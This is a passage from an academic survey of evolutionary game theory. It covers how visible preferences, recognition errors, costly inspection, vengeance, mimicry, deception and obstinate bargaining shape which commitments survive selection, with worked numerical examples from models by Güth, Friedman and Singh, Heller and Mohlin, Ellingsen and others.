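The mutants succeed at such low visibility because the pair gains even when only one of them tries to cooperate. They then get 5 between them, compared with 4 if both play B. In the earlier stag hunt, a one-sided attempt reduces the pair's total from 2 to 1, because whoever hunts stag alone gets nothing and the partner gets 1. Mutants who hunt stag only when they recognise another mutant average 1 − p + 3p² when they meet each other, which is more than the hare hunters' 1 only if p is above 1/3.

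One-sided attempts can also help in the demand game. Suppose everyone demands 1/3 or 2/3 of the pie with equal probability, and so earns 1/3 on average. Newcomers who demand 1/2 when they recognise each other do better than this only if p is above 3/5, because a demand of 1/2 often clashes with the demand of a partner who hasn't recognised them. But the newcomers could demand 1/3 instead. This earns them 1/3 for certain, as much as they would average by copying the population, and it raises an unsuspecting partner's average from 1/3 to 1/2. Newcomers who do this average

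1/3 + p(1 − p)/6

when they meet each other, so they can invade at any p strictly between 0 and 1. A wasteful mixture of demands that would last indefinitely with hidden preferences can therefore break up with very little visibility. The newcomers break it up by being soft on their own kind, at no material loss to themselves.

### When recognition is sometimes wrong

In Dekel and colleagues' model, players may fail to see an opponent's type but never mistake one type for another. Pardo (2015), in *A Note on The Evolution of Preferences*, attributes the strong effect of rare observations to this assumption. The published version, *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (2017), proves that all strict equilibria are stable if players' signals are almost uninformative, however often they receive them.

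Even a small error rate puts rare mutants at a disadvantage in the coordination game. Suppose everyone receives a signal of the opponent's type that is wrong 5% of the time. The mutants mistake one incumbent in twenty for a fellow mutant, play A and get nothing instead of 2. They lose only 0.1 per meeting with incumbents on average, but while they are rare, nearly all their meetings are with incumbents. They therefore earn less than the incumbents until they make up about 2.8% of the population.

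Errors also hurt a rare stubborn type. Suppose 1% of responders in the mini ultimatum game are vengeful, and proposers again misjudge one responder in twenty. Out of 1,000 responders, about 10 vengeful and 50 harmless ones will look vengeful. Only about 16% of those who look vengeful are, so a proposer still does best by offering them 0.1. Proposers make fair offers to people who look vengeful only when at least about 4.5% of all responders are vengeful. Below that share, vengeful responders get no better offers and lose 0.1 with each refusal, so they die out. Without errors, a single vengeful responder could prosper as long as p was above 0.1.

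This is consistent with the earlier finding by Heifetz and colleagues that overconfidence survives noisy observation. The errors in their example are limited in size, and players adjust their efforts gradually, so slight overconfidence draws a slight response. A proposer in the mini ultimatum game doesn't respond at all until the evidence is strong enough to justify switching to a different offer.

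### When it takes effort to find out

People can often learn more about a partner by asking around, checking references or watching closely, but this takes time and money. Frank includes the effort of inspecting a partner in a model of people who can commit themselves to doing something that will later seem unattractive, such as keeping a promise. In the model, committed and uncommitted people look different on average, but not reliably.

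If nearly everyone is committed, inspection isn't worth the effort and people deal with whoever comes along. Uncommitted people then find partners as easily as anyone else, exploit them and multiply. Once uncommitted people are common enough, others start inspecting again, and the uncommitted lose their advantage. The population therefore ends up with both types.

Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000) study a similar problem in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*. The first mover can play safe, which gives both players s, or trust the second mover. A trustworthy second mover rewards trust, and both get r. An untrustworthy one takes 1 and leaves the first mover with nothing. Informed first movers can see whether the second mover is trustworthy, and trust only if so. Uninformed first movers know only the share of trustworthy people, and trust everyone if it is above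 s/r.

Being informed reduces a player's payoff by C in every game, but the information is useful only to first movers. Each player moves first half of the time, so the cost per use is 2C. For example, let s be 0.2, r be 0.6 and C be 0.02. First movers then earn, after paying for any information:

| Share of trustworthy people | Informed first mover | Uninformed first mover |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
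| 20% | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Information is worth acquiring when the trustworthy share is between 2C/(r − s) and 1 − 2C/s, which is between 10% and 80% here. Below 10% there are too few trustworthy people to be worth looking for, and above 80% there are too few cheats to be worth avoiding.

The fortunes of the trustworthy depend on how many first movers are informed. If most people are trustworthy, a trustworthy second mover gets 0.6 from everyone. An untrustworthy one gets 1 from the uninformed but only 0.2 from the informed, who play safe. The two types do equally well when half of the first movers are informed, or in general when the informed share is

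(1 − r)/(1 − s).

When 80% of people are trustworthy and half the population is informed, neither share changes. Lowering the cost of information, C, raises the trustworthy share but not the informed share. If C falls to 0.01, the balance shifts to 90% trustworthy, with half the population still informed. The informed share needed for balance stays the same because it depends on the payoffs of second movers, who don't pay for the information.

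### Cycles of trust and suspicion

A population that starts away from this balance doesn't settle there if information spreads by selection. Suppose 90% are trustworthy. Uninformed players do better, so the informed share falls below half. Cheats then do better than trustworthy players, and the trustworthy share falls. Once it drops below 80%, the informed share starts to rise, but cheats keep spreading until more than half of the population is informed. When the trustworthy share has recovered to 80%, more than half are still informed, so it keeps rising. In the basic model, the two shares follow an ellipse around the balance point and keep returning to where they started.

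Güth and colleagues prove that the cycling doesn't depend on the simple linear process that produces the ellipse. The cycling does require that whether informed players do better depends only on the share of trustworthy players, and that whether trustworthy players do better depends only on the share of informed players.

In earlier work, Güth and Kliemt let people decide for themselves whether to buy information, which made a stable mixture possible. Choice seems to make the mixture stable by removing the delay in people's reactions. Everyone inspects as soon as fewer than 80% are trustworthy, and nobody does when more are, so the trustworthy share moves back towards 80%. People can presumably decide to check a partner faster than they can acquire a suspicious character, so the stable mixture seems the better guide to a market where references are for sale. Cycles seem more likely where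 suspicion is a habit people pick up from their parents.

But letting people choose whether to buy information has a disadvantage when trustworthy people are very rare. If fewer than 10% are trustworthy, nobody who weighs the gains will buy it, so first movers play safe with everyone and the trustworthy gain nothing. The trustworthy can spread only if some people buy information at a loss. Güth and colleagues suggest that zealots who hate being exploited might do this, and conclude that "'nosiness' may not be such a bad thing altogether." The zealots must have a larger effect than people who trust strangers by mistake, because those mistakes help the untrustworthy.

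Trustworthy types do worse when the signal is unreliable. If it is right 90% of the time for both types, the balance point in the same example falls from 80% trustworthy to about 64%, and the informed share needed to keep cheats from spreading rises from 50% to about 59%. If the signal is right only 65% of the time, nobody gains by paying for it, whatever the mix of types.

Trustworthy people also can't spread while they are rare unless the signal labels them trustworthy more than twice as often as it labels cheats trustworthy. This is because a first mover's trust raises a cheat's payoff by 0.8, but a trustworthy second mover's by only 0.4.

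The same reasoning gives a different mixture for vengeful responders in the mini ultimatum game. Suppose a proposer can pay 0.09 to learn a responder's type for certain. If the low offer, e, is 0.1, inspecting is worthwhile when between 9% and 90% of responders are vengeful. In that range, vengeful responders get fair offers and the others get 0.1, so the vengeful share grows. Above 90%, proposers stop inspecting and offer 1 to everyone.

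Vengeful responders then lose ground only by chance or when proposers occasionally make unfair offers by mistake, as happens when preferences are hidden. Trustworthy people, by contrast, give up 0.4 whenever they resist exploiting someone. The share of vengeful responders would stop falling at about 90%, where inspection starts again. Costly detection would therefore leave them in a large majority, but only if they made up more than 9% of responders at the start.

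### Vengeance with mistakes on both sides

In the trust game, the first mover could also deter exploitation by being known to take revenge. In *Equilibrium vengeance*, Friedman and Singh (2009) ask whether a taste for revenge can survive in a large population where people misjudge each other and sometimes act by mistake. Both players get 0 if the first mover opts out. If the first mover trusts and the partner cooperates, both get 1. If the partner defects instead, the partner gets 2 and the first mover gets −1.

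The first mover can then punish a partner who defects. Each unit of harm reduces the punisher's payoff by c, and a person with vengefulness v chooses to give up v to inflict v/c units of harm. Defecting brings the partner an extra 1, so a first mover known to be vengeful deters defection if v/c is more than 1, which means v must be larger than c.

Without any mistakes, a first mover earns 0 if v is below c and 1 if v is above c. *Equilibrium Vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2006), an earlier version of the paper, describes how two kinds of mistake change this pattern. If partners sometimes defect by accident, the most vengeful people lose the most by punishing them, so earnings fall as v rises further above c. If people also misjudge vengefulness, the sudden jump at c becomes a gradual rise. Earnings then have two peaks, one at v = 0 and one somewhat above c. People between the peaks punish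 defectors but deter few partners from defecting, so selection pushes them towards one peak or the other.

In Friedman and Singh's numerical example, c is 0.5 and a vengeful first mover has a v of 2, so an act of revenge takes 4 from the defector. People do the opposite of what they intend 5% of the time and misjudge a first mover's type 10% of the time. What happens depends on how many first movers are vengeful:

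| Vengeful share | Intended behaviour | Unvengeful first mover's payoff | Vengeful first mover's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3.6% | First movers opt out; partners would defect | −0.045 | −0.140 |
| 0.2% to 13.6% | Only the vengeful trust; partners cooperate with those who look vengeful | −0.036 | 0.418 |
| 75% or more | First movers trust; partners cooperate | 0.855 | 0.760 |

Two patterns of behaviour are possible where the first two ranges overlap. Between 13.6% and 75%, people randomise, and vengeful first movers still earn more than unvengeful ones. Above 75%, partners cooperate with everyone, so unvengeful first movers are equally protected and avoid the losses from taking revenge after accidental defections.

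The vengeful share therefore tends to rise when it is below 75% and fall when it is above. At exactly 75%, a partner should still think there is a 25% chance that a first mover who looks unvengeful is vengeful. The expected punishment for defecting is then a quarter of 4, or 1, which equals the gain from defecting, so partners are indifferent. Both types of first mover earn the same, about 0.73, when only about 8% of partners defect on first movers who look unvengeful.

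This arithmetic assumes a fixed degree of vengefulness, but in the full model the degree evolves too. More vengeful people are easier to recognise, so fewer partners defect on them, but they lose more whenever they take revenge. Friedman and Singh find that, if mistakes are not too common and perceptions not too precise, there are exactly two long-run equilibria. In one, nobody is vengeful and people hardly ever trust each other. In the other, vengeful and unvengeful people coexist, and trust benefits both sides.

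In the equilibrium with both vengeful and unvengeful people, better perception makes the vengeful milder, because they no longer have to be so extreme to be noticed. Yet people misjudge each other more often, because the milder types are harder to tell from the unvengeful, and this outweighs the improvement in perception. If avengers must give up more of their own payoff to inflict the same harm, the vengeful share rises, because each avenger inflicts less harm and deterring defection takes more of them.

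Friedman and Singh don't prove that a population would reach the equilibrium with both types. In their simulations, populations that started nearby seemed to approach it on average over time. They also note that vengefulness needs some way to get started in a population without it, because slight vengefulness doesn't deter anyone and, in a large population, only makes the vengeful person worse off. They suggest it might first become established in small groups.

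They expect the ultimatum game to work similarly if it includes the same kinds of noise. One equilibrium would have greedy offers and no vengeful responders, and the other would have more generous offers and a mix of vengeful and unvengeful responders. This is only a conjecture, but it fits the experimental finding that some people refuse low offers and others accept them. More generous offers would not make the population richer, as trust does.

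## Mimicry and deception about commitment

In these models, people misjudge each other by accident. But if a committed preference benefits its holder because others can see it, some people could gain by causing others to misjudge them. A mimic shows the signs of a commitment without having it, so others treat the mimic as well as they treat the committed type, but the mimic never makes the sacrifices the commitment requires. This is why Samuelson (2001), in *Introduction to the Evolution of Preferences*, wanted models to explain the visibility of preferences instead of assuming it.

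Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, put the objection more bluntly. Whenever the preferences in a population differ from material self-interest, it is advantageous to "mimic the existing preferences, while actually having material preferences". The signs would therefore have to evolve along with the preferences, and Samuelson writes that "all bets are off" once they do.

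### A responder who only looks vengeful

Suppose everyone in a large population playing the mini ultimatum game is vengeful, and a flushed face shows it. The small offer e is 0.1. Proposers offer 1 to anyone with a flushed face. Then a few mimics arrive who also have flushed faces but would accept 0.1.

While all offers are fair, mimics can become more common only by chance. But if proposers offer 0.1 by mistake 5% of the time, the vengeful earn 0.95 and the mimics 0.955, so the mimics slowly spread. As they do, more flushed responders accept the small offer, and proposers can learn this from their mistakes. Once fewer than 9/19 of flushed responders are vengeful, proposers switch to offering 0.1 to everyone who flushes, and the vengeful die out, as they do when preferences are hidden.

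The mimics spread slowly here because the vengeful rarely have to refuse anything. They would spread faster in the trust game in which first movers can take revenge. In the example where 75% of first movers were vengeful, both types earned about 0.73. A mimic who never took revenge would earn about 0.84 if partners took him for vengeful as often as they recognised truly vengeful players. Friedman and Singh (2004), in *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups*, call this the mimicry problem. A threat that people seldom have to carry out should therefore withstand mimics for longer than a promise that they often have to keep.

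### Deception as a costly skill

Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, let the ability to deceive evolve together with preferences. In their model, a type consists of a preference and a level of cognitive skill, n, which is a positive integer. Level 1 does not reduce its owner's material payoff. Each higher level reduces it by k_n, which increases with n.

When two people with different levels of skill meet, the more skilled one deceives the other with some probability, q. A deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim then chooses a best reply to that belief, so the deceiver can get the victim to take any action that is a best reply to some belief, but no other. If the deception fails, or if both people have the same level, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium.

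Heller and Mohlin call a population neutrally stable if all its types earn the same and no small group of newcomers can earn more. Dekel and colleagues use much the same test, but Heller and Mohlin compare earnings after a deduction for each type's skill. Their newcomers may include several types at once, which makes the test stricter. They also define efficiency differently, counting an outcome as efficient only if no other pair of actions gives the two players a higher total.

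Their main theorem is that in a stable population, everyone plays efficiently in every match. It covers games without ties, where any two outcomes differ in each player's payoff and in the pair's total. Part of the proof reuses the secret handshake argument for the most skilled people, who can't deceive each other. The other part concerns pairs of types that play efficiently with their own kind but not with each other. If one of the two became slightly more common, it would meet its own kind more often and earn more, so the mix would be unstable.

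If everyone plays the same efficient action, skill at deception brings no benefit, and people who don't spend resources on it do better. Everyone in a stable population therefore has skill level 1, the lowest, so newcomers who develop the skill can deceive them.

### When deceiving honest people pays

How much a deceiver can gain depends on two numbers. The deviation gain, g, is the most a player could add to their own payoff by switching to another action while the opponent keeps to the efficient one. The effective cost of deception, c, is the lowest value of

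k_n / q(n, 1)

among all levels above 1, where q(n, 1) is the probability that someone of level n deceives someone of level 1. A newcomer of level n gains g with probability q(n, 1) and pays k_n for certain, so deception pays if g is more than k_n/q(n, 1). Heller and Mohlin prove that an efficient action can be stable if and only if g is no larger than c.

The proof requires a punishment action, which keeps the opponent's payoff below the efficient level whatever the opponent does. The paper suggests that in bargaining, one side can punish the other by insisting on the whole surplus.

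In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each and someone who defects on a cooperator earns 4, so g is 1. Suppose the levels of skill have these costs and success rates:

| Level | Cost | Chance of deceiving level 1 | Cost divided by chance | Newcomer's payoff among cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 25% | 1.2 | 2.95 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 80% | 0.75 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 100% | 1.2 | 2.80 |

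The effective cost of deception is 0.75, which is less than 1, so level 3 newcomers can invade. They convince most cooperators that they will cooperate, and then defect. If level 3 cost 0.9, the newcomers would earn only 2.90 and could not invade.

When deception takes too little effort, no population playing the prisoner's dilemma is stable. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population would cycle endlessly between periods when nearly everyone is naive and cooperates, and periods when several levels of skill coexist and people play inefficiently.

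### Deceivers and victims side by side

Different levels of skill at deception can coexist permanently in games with ties. Heller and Mohlin's example is Rock-Paper-Scissors, in which the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1. Suppose people with level 2 always deceive those with level 1, but their skill reduces their payoff by 1, and level 3 would reduce it by more than 2. If 10% of people have level 1 and the rest have level 2, those with level 1 lose to the other 90% and average −0.9. Those with level 2 gain 0.1 on average by beating the 10%, but lose 1 for their skill, so they also average −0.9. This population is stable, even though everyone would earn 0 if nobody had the skill.

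Deceivers and victims can also coexist when preferences depend on the opponent's type, as in Herold and Kuzmics's model. Heller and Mohlin show this with a game in which each player can yield or hold out. For example, suppose both players earn 1 if both yield and nothing if both hold out. If only one holds out, that player earns 1.6 and the other earns 0.6. Level 2 lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 and always deceives level 1, while level 3 lowers it by 1.05. Everyone wants to yield to their own type and hold out against all others, but level 2 players can pass as level 1, so their victims yield.

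With equal numbers of each level, the victims average 0.8. The deceivers average 1.3, but their skill uses up 0.5, so they also end up with 0.8. If deceivers became more common, they would have fewer victims and would earn less than the victims do. A stubborn newcomer who always held out would never give way to a deceiver, but would still earn nothing, because everyone holds out against strangers.

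### What could keep a signal honest

To keep mimics out, a sign of vengefulness has to cost them more than it costs the vengeful. If a flushed face cost everyone 0.5, vengeful responders and mimics would both end up with about 0.5, and mimics would still have their small advantage when proposers made mistakes. An ordinary responder earns 0.1, so looking vengeful is worth 0.9 to a mimic. The sign keeps mimics out if it costs them more than 0.9, and the vengeful can still spread if it costs them less than 0.9.

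Emotions might work this way. In Frank's example, people can't easily control a blush, so a liar would have to stop feeling embarrassed to stop blushing. But the link between feelings and faces itself evolved. Heller and Mohlin quote a 2011 survey by Robson and Samuelson, who point out that mimicry is common among animals and that people often mislead others about their feelings. Anger seems easier to fake than a blush, and a bargainer has a reason to fake it. Commitment can still survive when the sign is imperfect. In Frank's inspection model, committed people persist alongside uncommitted ones because others look more carefully when cheats are common.

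A record of past conduct is harder to fake because a mimic has to behave like the committed type to get one. Suppose a responder who cares only about money has one more encounter ahead and receives an offer of 0.1. Refusing loses 0.1 now but gains 0.9 later if the next proposer checks the record and makes a fair offer because of it. The responder should refuse if the chance of this is more than 1/9. Records therefore make mimics act like the committed type, at least until their last encounter, so a genuine taste for revenge gives less of an advantage. But records can show who refuses unfair offers only if people have received some, so where everyone makes fair offers, a mimic's record looks the same as anyone else's.

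In *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018), strangers play a prisoner's dilemma after seeing a few of each other's past actions. A small share of players are committed types, and their presence undermines the ways others had proposed to sustain cooperation. Heller and Mohlin find a combination of strategies that still works, and show that it is essentially the only one that supports full cooperation when behaviour is steady over time. They haven't yet combined the two models to let people falsify their records.

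Friedman and Singh (2004) propose small groups with their own norms as a remedy for mimicry. They treat a norm as a trait of the group rather than of its members, and argue that such norms can keep vengefulness at an efficient level even if members also deal with outsiders. This is plausible where neighbours know who has actually taken revenge, but it doesn't help an outsider who meets only one member of the group.

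Gamba avoids the problem of mimicry with a model in which preferences are hidden, so mimics have no sign to copy. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue a game. Stopping at the first turn gives the first player 1 and the second player 0, stopping at the second gives them 0 and 2, and stopping at the third gives them 3 and 1. If nobody stops, they get 2 and 4. Altruists want the highest total, so they always continue. Selfish players wrongly expect others to stop, so they stop at the first opportunity and never discover their mistake. With these payoffs, altruists earn more on average once they make up over a quarter of the population. But a selfish first player who experimented with continuing would discover that altruists continue, and could then earn 3 by stopping at the third turn. The result therefore depends on selfish players not experimenting often enough to learn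 this.

### Which commitments survive deception

Heller and Mohlin answer only part of Samuelson's objection. They explain why some people can see through others, but they assume that people of equal skill see each other's preferences perfectly. Their model excludes mimics who need no extra skill to look vengeful. They also assume that victims never learn from being deceived, unlike the proposers who learned how reliable a signal a flushed face was. They argue that each deceiver tells a different story, so nobody hears the same one often enough to learn from it.

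Within these limits, deception doesn't generally make committed preferences stable. A commitment that wastes part of what the two players could earn is unstable in games without ties, however hard deception is. Even efficient commitments are fragile if they require players to pass up a material gain. Heller and Mohlin also study a version in which players who aren't deceived see each other's preferences only with probability p. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is then unstable at any p below 1, even if deception carries an extremely large fitness penalty. Outcomes that are both efficient and Nash equilibria, such as the even split in the three-demand game, can still be stable at every p.

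In that game, commitment also protects people from bluffs. Suppose being at level 2 lowers a player's payoff by 0.05 and lets the player deceive level 1 players half of the time. A deceiver can convince people who care only about their own share that it will demand 2/3 of the pie, and they will settle for 1/3. The deceiver gets 2/3 half of the time and 1/2 otherwise, which averages about 0.53 after subtracting the 0.05. The same bluff fails against people who insist on 1/2, because they never consider 1/3 their best demand. The deceiver then gets 0.45, while they get 0.5.

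The results are less favourable to stubborn responders in the mini ultimatum game. A population that makes fair offers and refuses unfair ones passes Heller and Mohlin's test, but so does one that makes unfair offers and accepts them. Both divide the whole pie, and nobody can gain by switching strategy. The test also counts a tie as survival, so it doesn't detect the slow spread of mimics when proposers make mistakes.

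Herold and Kuzmics found that, without deception, wasteful commitments can return if people can be hostile to other types. Heller and Mohlin show that when deception is possible but difficult enough, this still holds for outcomes in which everyone takes the same action. When deception is easy and nearly always works, only Nash equilibria remain.

Hostility can also make people develop skill only to avoid being fooled. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose everyone has skill level 2, cooperates with their own type and defects against all others, and that nobody can deceive them more than 20% of the time. Their skill reduces each person's payoff by 0.3, to 2.7. A newcomer with level 1 would avoid that reduction but earn at most 1, because the incumbents would recognise an outsider and defect.

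## Obstinate demands against adaptive bargainers

A bargainer who reads every opponent correctly may still do badly against one who never changes their demand. Ellingsen studies this contest between adaptive and obstinate agents in a model where demands spread or die out and are not derived from preferences. An obstinate agent is more rigid than a tough trader, who still responds to the terms on offer.

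When everyone knows the size of the pie, selection favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and the only stable outcome is an equal split. When the size is uncertain enough, adaptive agents survive alongside greedy obstinate ones, and some deals fail.

### Why insisting on half keeps greed out

As in the three-demand game, greedy newcomers can spread through a population of adaptive agents who split the pie equally, but obstinate agents who insist on half can stop them. In the 1995 version of the paper, Ellingsen calls their strategy "fair" and describes it as accepting any share of at least half and rejecting anything smaller. Fair and adaptive agents always split the pie equally, so in a population of just these two types everyone earns 0.5. A newcomer who demands x, which is more than half, gets x from adaptive agents and nothing from fair ones. If adaptive agents make up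 a share a of the population, the newcomer can enter only if

ax > 1/2.

A demand of 0.6 is advantageous only when adaptive agents make up more than 83% of the population, and a demand of 0.9 only when they make up more than 56%. No demand is advantageous when they make up less than half. Dawid and Dermietzel report that the populations that resist newcomers in Ellingsen's model are those in which more than half of the agents are fair and the rest are adaptive.

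Half the pie is the largest fixed demand that two agents can both make and still reach a deal. Agents who always demand less can also reach deals with each other, but they leave part of the pie for others to take.

However, the protection can gradually disappear. Fair and adaptive agents earn the same as long as everyone splits equally, so the proportion of fair agents can fall by chance. It also tends to fall when a few greedy agents are present, because an adaptive agent gets 1 − x from each of them and a fair agent gets nothing.

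### What happens without a fair majority

A simple illustration, which is not Ellingsen's full model, shows how much greed can waste. Suppose there are only two types: adaptive agents, who split equally with each other, and obstinate agents, who all demand the same x above half. If h is the obstinate share, an obstinate agent earns (1 − h)x, because it gets nothing from its own kind. An adaptive agent earns h(1 − x) + (1 − h)/2. The two are equal when

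h = 2x − 1.

If there are fewer obstinate agents than this, they earn more than adaptive ones and spread. If there are more, they meet each other too often and decline. At the balance point everyone earns 2x(1 − x), and a deal fails only when two obstinate agents meet:

| Obstinate demand | Obstinate share | Deals that fail | Everyone's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | 4% | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 36% | 0.32 |
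| 0.9 | 80% | 64% | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 96% | 0.02 |

If an agent who demands 0.8 enters the population in the first row, four-fifths of the agents it meets are adaptive, so it earns 0.64 on average, while everyone else earns 0.48. Agents who demand 0.8 reach deals with the same opponents as agents who demand 0.6, so they always earn a third more, and they completely replace the agents who demand 0.6. The population then moves to the second row, where everyone earns 0.32. Total gains have fallen by a third, even though selection favoured the higher-earning type at each step.

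Fair newcomers can't reverse this while they are rare. In the second row, a fair newcomer gets half from the 40% who are adaptive and nothing from the rest, an average of 0.2. An agent who demands 0.9 would earn 0.36, so demands keep rising.

The end of the process depends on what adaptive agents do when an opponent leaves them nothing. They are then indifferent between accepting and refusing:

- If they accept, agents who demand the whole pie earn exactly twice as much as adaptive agents, whatever the mix. The adaptive agents die out, and everyone who is left earns nothing. A few fair agents can now enter, because they at least earn something from each other, and the population can return to an equal split.
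- If they refuse, demanding everything is useless, and the best demand is one step below the whole pie. When agents can choose only multiples of a tenth, this is 0.9. When they can choose multiples of a hundredth, it is 0.99. No rare newcomer can then do better, so nearly all of the pie goes to waste for good.

Unlike the illustration, Ellingsen's model allows every fixed demand, including half. When the size of the pie is known, no wasteful mixture is stable in this model. Greedy and adaptive agents coexist in it as a result of uncertainty about the size of the pie.

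Tough behaviour can nevertheless survive without such uncertainty. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* finds that it does so in a two-stage version of the demand game, where almost the whole surplus may be wasted. Poulsen (2003), in *On Efficiency, Tie Breaking Rules and Role Assignment Procedures in Evolutionary Bargaining*, finds that the waste can depend crucially on how players break ties. According to the published version, players lose the whole surplus under certain tie-breaking rules in the limit as the number of possible demands approaches infinity. In the illustration, the whole surplus is also lost in this limit if adaptive agents refuse an offer of nothing.

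Flexibility also encourages greedier demands when people choose their commitments deliberately. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) considers two players who must each give something up to commit to a demand. If one commits to half, the other can avoid that sacrifice by staying flexible. But if the other stays flexible, the first player has a reason to demand the whole pie instead.

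### Breakdown and recovery

A fair majority seems to persist if the population starts with one and nothing disturbs it. In *Evolutionary Models of Bargaining*, Carpenter (2002) simulated a version of Ellingsen's model with 1,000 agents and no mutations. Dawid and Dermietzel report that the population reached one of Ellingsen's equal-split states only if it included a minimum share of fair agents.

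Dawid and Dermietzel used 100 agents and let each one switch to a random strategy in 1% of its updates. Agents could demand any multiple of a tenth of the pie. When all the agents were obstinate, they quickly settled on an equal split and stayed there. Adding the adaptive strategy made the equal split much less secure.

In a typical run, the equal split lasted until about period 25,000 of 50,000. By then, adaptive agents had replaced many of the fair ones, partly by chance and partly because they could exploit some agents who had briefly demanded only 0.2. A few agents who demanded the whole pie then appeared and did very well. They wiped out both the adaptive and the fair agents, and almost every deal failed.

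Recovery took nearly 10,000 periods. Agents demanding more than half appeared first, alongside others that accepted the remainder. Adaptive agents thrive in such a population, so they came back, and greedy agents followed them. This cycle repeated until a population of fair agents happened to emerge after one of the breakdowns.

The loss in payoffs from breakdowns depended on how agents learned. In one set of runs, all agents updated at the same time, every 50 periods. The average payoff was 0.297 when each agent copied the most successful of five others, and 0.46 when each copied the most successful agent in the whole population. If every deal had succeeded, the average would have been 0.5.

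The equal split broke down more often when agents copied the highest earner in the whole population. Two mutants could be enough to start a breakdown. If an adaptive mutant met a mutant who demanded less than half, the adaptive one earned more than the fair agents, and the whole population copied it. Greedy agents could then enter. But the population left each bad state quickly, so it soon returned to the equal split.

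These results are compatible with Ellingsen's result, which concerns whether a population can resist a small disturbance. In Dawid and Dermietzel's model, disturbances never stop, and over thousands of periods they can add up to a large one. Ellingsen's result better describes how a population behaves between breakdowns, which can be most of the time.

### When the size of the pie is uncertain

An obstinate agent who fixes an amount in advance may ask for too much when the pie is small and too little when it is large, which can help adaptive agents. As a made-up example, suppose the pie is equally likely to be any size between 0.5 and 1.5. Obstinate agents choose an amount before they learn the size, while adaptive agents see the size first and take whatever their opponent leaves.

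If everyone is obstinate and demands 0.5, deals fail whenever the pie is smaller than 1, so each agent earns 0.25 on average. An adaptive newcomer always reaches a deal and earns 0.5 on average. Insisting on half of the average pie therefore no longer protects a population against newcomers.

If everyone is adaptive, each earns 0.5. An obstinate newcomer who demands 0.75 gets it three times out of four and earns about 0.56 on average, so this type can enter the population. One who demands 1.2 gets it only three times out of ten and earns 0.36. Uncertainty about the pie limits greed because greedier demands fail more often, even against opponents who are willing to give way. This limit was absent when the pie was known.

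In the example, the population settles with about 19% of agents obstinate and demanding about 0.68. Both types then earn about 0.47, about 9% of deals fail, and no other fixed demand can enter the population. Adaptive agents earn less than obstinate ones when facing adaptive opponents, but they make up for it by always getting something from obstinate opponents when the pie is large.

This has the same form as Ellingsen's result, but in the example even slight uncertainty lets adaptive agents enter a population in which everyone makes the same fixed demand, whereas Ellingsen finds that they need a sufficiently noisy environment. Khan (2018), in *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining*, reports that with some perturbation in the size of the pie, Ellingsen's stable population consists only of fair agents. Adaptive agents would also need more uncertainty if flexible reasoning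 reduced their payoff, as it does in Abreu and Sethi's *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*.

### Responding to past demands

Ellingsen's adaptive agents know whom they are facing, whereas Khan's know only what people demanded in the previous period. Each of Khan's agents makes one demand and uses it against everyone else in the population. Sometimes the agent chooses this demand by applying a rule to a sample of past demands. At other times it keeps its own demand or copies one from another agent who follows the same rule.

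The rules can be almost anything, except that if every demand in the sample is x, the agent must demand x or 1 − x. This allows both imitation and taking what others leave. Selection acts on the rules, so a population can last only if its different rules keep earning the same.

Khan proves that this is possible only if each agent sticks to one demand, as if it were obstinate. When agents make different demands, their earnings are equal only if a particular number of agents make each demand, so an agent that switched demands would make earnings unequal.

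For example, take ten agents, six pessimists and four optimists. A pessimist expects opponents to make the highest demand in the sample and asks for the rest of the pie. An optimist expects the lowest demand and also asks for the rest. Suppose the pessimists start by demanding 2/5 and the optimists 3/5, and that everyone sees all past demands. The pessimists see a highest demand of 3/5 and ask for 2/5 again, while the optimists see a lowest demand of 2/5 and ask for 3/5 again. Demands therefore never change, even though all ten agents respond to what they see. The two types also earn the same on average. A pessimist gets 2/5 from every opponent, while an optimist gets 3/5 from each of the six pessimists and nothing from the other three optimists, which averages 2/5.

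Although the two rules earn the same, Khan classifies this population as unstable. If a mutant who demands 3/5 replaces one pessimist, the remaining pessimists still earn 0.4, but the optimists and the mutant earn 0.33. Khan's test rules out any population in which a mutant can do as well as one incumbent rule while another incumbent rule does better. The only population that passes is one in which everyone demands half.

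This is weaker evidence against lasting waste than it may seem. After the mutation, selection favours the pessimists and so tends to restore the original numbers, just as it restored the mix of modest and greedy demands when preferences were hidden. Khan also cites Skyrms's 1994 argument that mixed populations may be stable, though random shocks would tend to move them towards an equal split.

The restriction on rules also helps protect the equal split from invaders. An agent who sees only demands for half has to demand half, because x and 1 − x are then the same. The restriction therefore excludes a newcomer who always demands 0.6. Such a newcomer would probably fail anyway while rare, because opponents who can't recognise it have no reason to lower their demands.

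Populations in which everyone demands the same share, more than half, are usually easy to invade. If everyone demands 0.8, all deals fail, and a newcomer who demands 0.2 gets it from everyone. Each incumbent gets 0.8 from the newcomer and nothing from the others. The newcomer therefore earns more than the incumbents if the population has more than five members. In a population of four, it averages 0.2 per encounter while each incumbent averages 0.27, so giving way helps each rival more than it helps the newcomer. Selection acts on relative earnings, which is also why it favoured spite in small populations.

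### When two commitments meet

The models predict waste under different conditions:

| Model | When waste can last |
|---|---|
| Ellingsen, known pie | Never in a stable population |
| Ellingsen, uncertain pie | When there is enough uncertainty |
| Dawid and Dermietzel | In repeated episodes, if agents keep trying random strategies |
| Poulsen, two-stage demand game | Under certain tie-breaking rules, if two players may have the same role |
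| Khan | Never in a population that passes the stability test |

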